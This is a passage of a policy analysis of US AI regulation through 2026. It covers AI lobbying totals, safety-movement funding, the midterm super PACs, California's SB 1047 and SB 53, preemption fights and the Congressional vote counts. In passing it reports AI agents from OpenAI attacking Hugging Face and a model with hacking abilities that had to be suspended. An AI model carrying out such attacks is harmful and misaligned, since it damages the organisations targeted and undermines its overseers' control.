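Federal lobbyists must report their clients and the subjects they lobby on. The form has no category for AI, so researchers search the descriptions lobbyists write. The watchdog OpenSecrets counts organisations whose lobbyists mention AI. Its figures for 2022 and 2023 appear in Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*; the 2024 figure is in Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025); and the 2025 figure is in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.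 Tanglis and O'Grady instead count individual lobbyists, including those who mention data centres or self-driving vehicles.

The amounts spent on AI lobbying are much harder to find, because organisations report only a single total for all their lobbying. Tech Newsday's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI* (2024) gives such a total for 2023. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) estimates what lobbying firms earned from AI work in 2025, and Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) gives a figure for early 2026.

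| Period | Organisations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists working on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% | AI share unknown |
| 2023 | 451 | 2,210 | 17% | $957 million, on all subjects |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% | AI share unknown |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 | 26% | Almost $130 million in fees for AI work |
| January–March 2026 | | | | Over $53 million in AI-related revenue |

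The number of AI lobbyists grew by 66% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025. An earlier Public Citizen report, which The Hill covered, also found an increase, from 272 clients in 2022 to 566 in 2023. Both figures are well above those from OpenSecrets.

The two Bloomberg figures can't measure the same thing. Oprysko reports that the early 2026 figure was 36% higher than a year before, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Law calls $37.2 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 a record, but that is less than $39 million. The table therefore isn't evidence that spending jumped from about $37 million to $53 million within a few months.

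Disclosures miss some lobbying. A lobbyist who reports working on "energy infrastructure" may be lobbying for data centres, as Tanglis and O'Grady note. Data-centre companies also lobby in the meetings where electricity regulators and grid operators set rules, and lobbying reports don't cover those meetings. Federal filings also leave out lobbying in the states, whose legislatures have written most American AI law.

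These counts also make some lobbying look newer or more relevant than it is. Truthout, republishing an OpenSecrets analysis, describes weapons makers that added the words "artificial intelligence" to their long-standing requests for missiles and submarines. Bloomberg Government quotes the head of one lobbying firm as saying, "There is no such thing as an AI client." A lobbyist who mentions AI once counts as much as one who works on nothing else. The American Hospital Association and the Retail Industry Leaders Association are on Public Citizen's list of the 31 largest employers of AI lobbyists, though neither has an obvious interest in how OpenAI tests a frontier model.

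The filings also don't record which side a lobbyist was on. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist–client pairs Public Citizen counted in 2025, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the other 18%. The difference in money is probably larger. Microsoft reported spending $10.1 million on all its lobbying that year, while governance groups typically spend in the low six figures or less. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, compared with the $24.2 million Meta spent in 2024.

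### Did lobbying cause the failure or follow the pressure?

AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then rose sharply in 2023, when attention, public concern and the number of AI bills in Congress also rose. The increase in lobbying looks like a response to the prospect of regulation, because companies hire lobbyists when a law becomes possible. The amount of lobbying would therefore be a poor guide to what caused the other increases. Public Citizen reasoned the same way in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, predicting more lobbying in 2024 because agencies had to carry out President Biden's executive order and Congress was considering a range of bills.

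Lobbying grew by 40% in 2024 even though searches about extinction had dropped, which suggests that it doesn't simply follow public attention. Some of that growth had little to do with safety rules, since companies in every sector were starting to use AI and many wanted government contracts. Some of it was aimed at changing the law in the industry's favour, above all through preemption, which companies may find easier when the public is paying less attention.

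Showing that lobbying worked is harder. Congress fails to pass most bills, so the lack of AI legislation is weak evidence, although lawmakers and lobbyists cited it as a sign of success in the 2024 Associated Press story. Lobbyists also have a reason to take credit for inaction that would have happened anyway. A better test would compare similar bills that faced different amounts of lobbying, or trace changes in a bill's text to the companies that asked for them. The documents about OpenAI and the AI Act come closest to the second kind of evidence, while the American totals don't connect lobbying to changes in any bill's text.

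Lobbying and public pressure can also increase each other. When public alarm makes a law more likely, the industry hires lobbyists to stop it, and the bill stalls. Voters who notice may then get angrier, as some did about data centres in 2026. Over those years, more lobbyists coincided with more state laws, but that doesn't mean lobbyists wanted the laws.

### Who pays for the warnings

The safety movement also has rich backers. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. Some of its members consider preventing human extinction a top priority. Weiss-Blatt names Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried as the main donors and estimates that effective altruism has put $1.6 billion into organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

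About $780 million of that total consists of grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. Two of the three grant categories cover global catastrophic risks in general, so they may include money for work on dangers other than AI. Another $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute. Weiss-Blatt doesn't itemise the remaining $150 million or so. The total isn't comparable to the $130 million that lobbying firms earned from AI in one year, because it covers money received over many years, some of it still unspent, and much of it paid for research.

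*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay by Landau-Taylor (2025), reports that Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million for AI governance in 2023 to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, and about $15 million to small AI policy organisations in 2024. These sums are large for a field in which many groups spend a few hundred thousand dollars a year on lobbying, but small compared with what the technology companies spend.

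The movement uses the same methods as the industry. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the Associated Press that offering to answer technical questions is "incredibly powerful" because "you are not asking them to support X bill or oppose Y bill". Tegmark got access to the Senate's Insight Forums. Safety groups also fight over definitions. The Future of Life Institute proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which it said would cover fewer than ten systems. By Weiss-Blatt's account, the Center for AI Safety had earlier proposed banning open-source models above 10²³, a threshold a hundred times lower. That ban would have outlawed Meta's Llama 2, which people were already using.

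Weiss-Blatt concludes from the funding that a few billionaires manufactured the alarm. The money probably helps explain how the subject reached lawmakers so quickly, since the people who wrote the briefings had to be paid, but it explains public opinion much less well. Open Philanthropy was already making large grants in 2017, but American concern about AI didn't jump until after ChatGPT came out. Warnings of extinction, the donors' main message, also ranked last in the Seismic Foundation's message test.

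Defenders of the movement can add that a warning isn't false just because someone paid for it. Some readers made a similar point in reply to Weiss-Blatt, arguing that people worry because the technology is improving fast and long-term dangers are plausible. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, which a paid campaigner would be unlikely to do. But the same reasoning applies to the industry, so a claim that safety tests would slow useful research isn't false just because Meta paid someone to make it.

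Landau-Taylor instead argues that the movement's donors were sincere but made the problem worse. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, warnings about superintelligence inspired the founders of OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If he is right, people worried about AI helped create the industry they now want to restrain. That would be a serious failure of judgment, but it doesn't fit well with the idea of a campaign designed to hold AI back.

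### Was doom a sales pitch?

Critics also accuse the companies of spreading the alarm themselves. Some say that a chief executive who calls his product dangerous is also telling investors how powerful it is. Others say that big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Yew and Judge (2025), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), make a related criticism in a paper subtitled *How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*.

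OpenAI's conduct in Europe is the best evidence of some kind of duplicity, because the company praised regulation in public while privately lobbying to lighten it. But this lobbying counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted heavy rules to keep out rivals, since a company with that plan would have asked to be in the high-risk category. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly says that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation rather than sought new barriers.

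The claim that AI companies warn of extinction to attract investors is harder to test. The warnings coincided with enormous investment, but so did the release of products that people paid for. Several founders held these fears before they had anything to sell, and Hinton and most other signatories of the extinction statement had no AI company to promote. The warnings were also risky advertising, since people who believe them may ask for the product to be banned. Executives can profit from warnings they believe, so evidence that they profited doesn't show whether they were sincere.

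### The super PACs of 2026

Leaders of AI companies funded groups on both sides of the debate over regulation in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave it $25 million. Public First started some months later to counter it and wanted stricter regulation.

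Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the Public First network, on condition that the money not go into elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. The condition may not matter much in practice, because money for a group's policy work frees other donations for campaigns.

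NDTV Profit reports the results a few days after the vote, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending on the Bores race | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

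Leading the Future's best-known success was Bores's defeat in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Money alone can't explain the result, because Bores's side spent almost twice as much and lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future defeated an author of one safety law, but Lasher may well vote for another in Congress.

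The network also lost donors because of the victory. Brockman dropped a plan to give a second $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't donate again. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, by Sledge's count, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

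Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The timing makes that likely, but a super PAC that mainly wants allies in Congress has good reason to back probable winners in any year.

### Why the totals differ

The networks' figures add up to at least $117 million. Stan gives a figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, citing writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. In mid-August the same tracker had shown $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent in federal races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). In a July article, Stan wrote of hundreds of millions.

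Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure includes. The tracker's $79 million covers only races for Congress, so it leaves out spending such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race. Public First's $63 million is the group's own number and may include spending on staff, research or advertisements that don't name a candidate. The "hundreds of millions" figure covers more groups and includes pledges, some of which never arrived, such as Brockman's second donation. Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million and ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

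### What the winners owe

Leading the Future could have reached its 85% success rate without influencing any race. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning before it spent anything, and that the other eight had a 40% chance. The expected number of winners would be 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2, or about 86%. These odds are made up, but they are consistent with the network's habit of backing candidates in safe seats.

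Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that it had less influence. If all its candidates had started with even odds, it would have won 8.5 races on average, and chance could explain the difference between that and its ten wins. A group that chose the hardest races could change more outcomes than its rival and still lose most of its races. The large swing to the Democrats also makes both records harder to interpret. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, but so did many Republicans whom neither had helped.

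Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want, either. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, later supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, but he might have held that view without the money.

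The spending could still have influenced legislators in ways that election results don't show. A state legislator who watched the Bores race may have decided not to pursue AI legislation, or may have noticed that Public First would spend $15 million to defend someone like her. Counting the AI bills that legislators dropped or softened after June 2026 would measure this influence better than counting seats. In Congress, a few members who will take calls from Leading the Future's donors when a bill reaches committee could be enough to delay it, even if the donors don't have 41 loyal allies.

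## What shifts in concern have done to safety laws

The last claim of the waning thesis is that safety regulation became less likely after 2023. On a first look, this was wrong about the states and mostly right about the federal government. In 2023 no American state had a law on the safety of frontier models, but by December 2026 California, New York and Illinois each had one. All three laws came after commentators had declared that the moment for regulation was over. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and the reporting duties that President Biden imposed in 2023 were no longer in force.

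### Biden's order and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its strictest safety rule, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies didn't need permission to train or release such a model, but they had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the model from theft. They also had to share the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to build. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

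The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order* reports that 69% of 1,132 registered voters polled supported the order, including 64% of Republicans, and 15% opposed it. The institute campaigns for rules like these, so its wording may have raised support, but the bias would have to be very large to reverse the result.

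President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed another order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed officials to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. In a fact sheet, the White House (2025) presented the repeal as fulfilling a promise.

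The change of president, rather than a loss of public concern, explains the repeal of the executive order. Pew found almost the same level of concern in August 2024 as in the summer of 2023. A president can issue or repeal an executive order with one signature, and Congress had never written the reporting duties into a statute, so they lasted less than fifteen months.

### One senator's two bills

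California offers the best comparison of a strict bill with a mild one, because State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both. The strict bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

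The legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He thought it could give people a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe". In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on narrower AI risks.

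After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was meant to follow the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared the two bills in July 2025, when the legislature could still change any part of SB 53. The table includes changes that the committee proposed.

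| | SB 1047 | SB 53 as of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developer must have a comprehensive one before training starts | Developer must publish and follow one, but chooses its content |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to | Developer must disclose whether it can |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer publishes its reasoning |
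| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None; incident reports go to the attorney general |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client alert *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), summarizes the law as a duty to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

Wiener's July draft still defined large developers by the 10²⁶ threshold, which is odd if the first bill failed because Newsom objected to size thresholds. The draft partly addressed that objection by letting the attorney general update the definition from 2027. But the main difference between the bills is that Wiener dropped most of the duties the first one would have placed on companies.

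### Why California acted in a quiet year

News coverage of Adam Raine's suicide can't explain the state Senate's vote for SB 53, though a public scare is the usual explanation for a new safety law. The Senate had already passed the bill by 37 votes to none before the committee's hearing on 16 July 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August, after the coverage, and Newsom signed the bill about a month later. The coverage may have made it easier for him to sign.

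Because the bill was mild, it faced less opposition. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it, but the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations asked only for amendments. The bill was also based on a report by Newsom's own working group, so he could sign it without appearing to change his mind.

Federal policy had changed too. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Biden's order still required developers to report to the federal government at the same 10²⁶ threshold, and the veto message cited the work of the US AI Safety Institute as a reason for patience. A year later, the order was no longer in force. Newsom said in his signing statement that California was protecting its residents "while pressing the federal government to act on national standards", according to MLex's *California AI safety law targeting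 large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025). Federal deregulation may therefore have made a state law more likely, much as the thermostat model would predict, although here the governor reacted rather than the public.

People who think public pressure faded after 2023 could answer that SB 53 supports them, because a law that lets companies write their own safety plans is much less than the pause letter asked for. They are right that the law is less strict, but their argument would be stronger if a state had enacted a bill like SB 1047 in 2023, when alarm was high. No state did, so nobody knows whether a frightened legislature and governor would have accepted one.

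### The moratorium and the order against state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them. The first serious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans put in the 2025 budget bill. This type of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than 60 votes. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

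The 99 votes against the moratorium are better evidence that almost no senator wanted to be seen defending it than that all 99 had opposed it from the start. If they had, it wouldn't have been in the majority's own bill, and supporters have little reason to vote on the record for a provision that is certain to lose. The vote also came during one of the periods when AI risk was getting the least attention, which counts against the idea that regulation is safe from industry only while the public is alarmed.

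The obstacles in Congress that help the industry block safety bills worked against it here, because preemption needs a statute too.

The administration then tried to curb state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. It told the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones and bar the states that had them from part of a federal broadband fund. It also told Trump's advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. An order can't strike down a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), raised this objection at once, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President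 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### What the states did next

The order may have deterred some states, but others still passed AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's safety law, the RAISE Act, the same month. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. WilmerHale describes both as replicas of SB 53. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

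Utah's safety bill failed. HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, which made it about as mild as SB 53. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" and thought the bill couldn't be fixed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but the bill evidently didn't stop him from winning.

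Colorado weakened a law it had already passed. Its AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive state AI law, would have required risk assessments to guard against discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Trump criticized it by name in his order, and both Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

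The lawsuits probably influenced Colorado, though a state can also reconsider a law without federal pressure. Either way, the case offers little evidence about concern over extinction or loss of control, because the Act regulated employers and lenders more than the training of frontier models.

These are a few famous bills out of many. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which (about 12%) became law. The count includes all AI bills, such as those on deepfakes and chatbots, so 12% can't serve as a base rate for safety bills. But since so few AI bills pass, the failure of any one bill is only weak evidence of public indifference.

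### Delay in Brussels, voluntary rules in Washington

The European Union delayed part of its AI Act just as the second wave of alarm was beginning. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of those duties had been due to start in August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents eleven days before the amending law took effect, so European lawmakers must have agreed on the delay before the disclosure. The delay applies to AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit, and the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models are separate.

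In the United States, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mostly about cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government 30 days with an advanced model before other trusted partners get it. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, a point the White House stresses in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

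The administration did intervene at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials could evidently restrain a single company without a general law, but other developers couldn't tell from this case what the government would require of them.

In September, most Americans told pollsters that they wanted independent safety standards. On the 29th, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and with alarm near its highest, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord. It provides for auditors inside and outside the companies to assess safety, and it leaves open the possibility of later regulation. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press describes as largely a set of voluntary measures.

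### Do laws follow the peaks?

The table lists the main decisions in order. Its labels for attention are rough because they come from search data, view counts and scattered news counts.

| Date | Measure | Content | Attention to AI risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Biden's executive order | Developers report training plans and test results | High among governments, falling in searches | President signed |
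| Sept 2024 | California SB 1047 | Safety duties, shutdown ability, liability, new board | Low | Governor vetoed |
| Jan 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Ends the reporting duties | Low | New president signed |
| July 2025 | Moratorium on state laws | No state AI laws for ten years | Low | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Sept 2025 | California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Brief rise after suicide stories | Governor signed |
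| Dec 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and funding limits against state laws | Low | President signed |
| Dec 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Low | Governor signed |
| May 2026 | Colorado's rewritten AI Act | Notices replace risk assessments | Rising, mostly over data centres | Governor signed |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53 | Rising | Became law |
| July 2026 | EU delay | High-risk duties start later | Second wave beginning | Took effect |
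| Sept 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary audits | Very high | President and six executives signed |

Binding AI safety laws did not cluster around the peaks in attention in 2023 and late 2026. Each peak produced a measure that a president could sign alone. The first was an order that included reporting duties, and the second was an accord that did not. California and New York passed their laws between the two peaks.

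A delayed effect fits better. Laws take time to write, and one can trace SB 53 back through the working group and the veto of SB 1047 to the arguments of 2023. On this account, the alarm led to a law two years later, in a milder form. But if the delay can be any length, one can connect any law to any earlier scare. The account would gain support if legislatures passed many more safety laws in 2027 and 2028 than in 2025 and 2026. Bills can also draw attention to AI risk. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

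How strict a bill is and who can block it explain more of these outcomes than shifts in concern do. Within a year, California's governor vetoed a bill with heavy duties and signed one with lighter duties. Strictness alone doesn't explain what happened in Utah, where a bill as light as the one California passed died after the White House objected. The obvious difference is that the Republicans who ran Utah's Senate risked angering a president of their own party, while Democrats in California and New York did not.

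This pattern comes from about a dozen well-known cases, and a few more cases like Utah's would change it. Legislators may also have held back some bills because they expected to lose, and a table of decisions can't include those.

### The safety institutes under new names

Anthony Downs thought that agencies founded at a peak of concern usually outlast it. The institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the Bletchley summit both did, though both were renamed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was still testing unreleased models in September 2026, when The Next Web reported on its work in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

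The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what evaluations the institute still does and how changes in leadership and staff have affected its independence.

The names reflect a real change in focus. The Congressional Research Service describes a move away from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, towards AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. Some work fits under both headings, such as testing whether a model can hack into a company. Testing whether a model would deceive its developers fits less clearly under security.

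The American institute also never had much power. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. The agreements didn't cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish test results. An institute like this can survive a loss of public interest partly because it requires so little of the companies.

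### A ceiling or a floor

Preemption was the main dispute as the new Congress approached. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and could pay up to $1 million for each day they broke the safety rules. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of models for three years.

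Safety groups praised the duties but criticized the exchange. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor into a ceiling, and his group ran ads against it in Trahan's home state. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in general in court.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, a week after news of the attack on Hugging Face. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of SB 53 and the measures modeled on it.

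On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption". If the federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, while one state allowed 24 hours and another allowed 30 days, a ceiling would override both state rules, but a floor would override only the 30-day rule. Real laws are harder to rank. If one state required audits but not incident reports, and another required incident reports but not audits, someone would have to decide whether either law was more protective than the federal one.

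A federal floor also gives the industry much less of what it wants. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether companies would have "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler said that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard. The stricter the floor, the fewer differences would remain between states.

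The rewrite makes Republican support harder to win, because preemption was the most valuable thing Democrats could offer Republicans in return for safety duties. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also require companies to disclose when they use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, and to submit to audits when they do.

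Governors of both parties took a middle position. On 22 November they asked for a national framework in which the federal government handles national and international risks and the states govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Taken literally, this division would leave the subject of SB 53 to Congress.

### The votes in the next Congress

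From January 2027 the Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump then vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
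| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

It is easy to imagine four Republican senators voting for a mild bill, but getting eleven would require a quarter of the party's senators to defy their own president. The figures in the table also depend on every Democrat voting yes, which is unlikely while the party disagrees about preemption.

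Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, described two ways AI rules could get past the president in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Democrats could attach the rules to a bill that has to pass every year, or a crisis could create enough support to overcome his opposition. Mills thought legislation was much more likely than people expected. None of the three speakers at the December panel expected a comprehensive law within a year, though Schruers expected some federal movement.

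Trump might also sign an AI bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats could align their proposals with the framework published in March, in which the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs and respect intellectual property, among other things. Daniels's list doesn't include safety tests for frontier models. The bill Trump is most likely to sign may therefore do little about catastrophic risk.

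In early December, the Associated Press found no consensus in Congress on what a final bill should contain. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, ongoing independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the Senate committee that handles most AI bills, opposes a comprehensive override of state laws.

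States may well act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, is leaving the California legislature for the House of Representatives, where he will have a vote on whatever national law replaces it.

### Should anyone legislate at a peak of alarm?

The case for passing safety laws quickly starts with the table of votes. If only a crisis can produce 31 Republican votes in the House, supporters who wait for calm will lose. A second reason comes from the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which warns that AI could advance so suddenly that a society waiting for firmer evidence would be too late to reduce the risk.

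The same report also gives the counterargument that measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. The EU postponed many of its AI Act's duties before they took effect, and Colorado replaced its law two years after passing it. Neither law was a panicked reaction to a disaster, so more haste would presumably have made things worse. Alarmed legislators also tend to write rules about the latest incident, such as rules on chatbots after a teenager's death or on hacking after the attack on Hugging Face, but the next serious failure could be of a different kind.

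But lawmakers can quickly pass a law that took longer to write. Obernolte and Trahan had published their long draft six weeks before the attack, and several state laws were already available to copy. In John Kingdon's model, a policy window helps most when proposals are ready beforehand, as they were here.

Campaigners for a pause offer another answer to the problem of haste. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, which launched a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier development. He argues that a halt would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. But a compulsory halt would itself require a law, far stricter than SB 1047, that would have to get past the same Senate and president.

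Congress could also put the general principle into law while it has the votes and let an agency set thresholds and test methods, as the July 2025 draft of SB 53 left the definition of a large developer to California's attorney general. The agency could then update the rules as the technology changes, but a later president could tell it to relax them. Because Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, supporters of regulation would want the statute to require at least testing and reporting.
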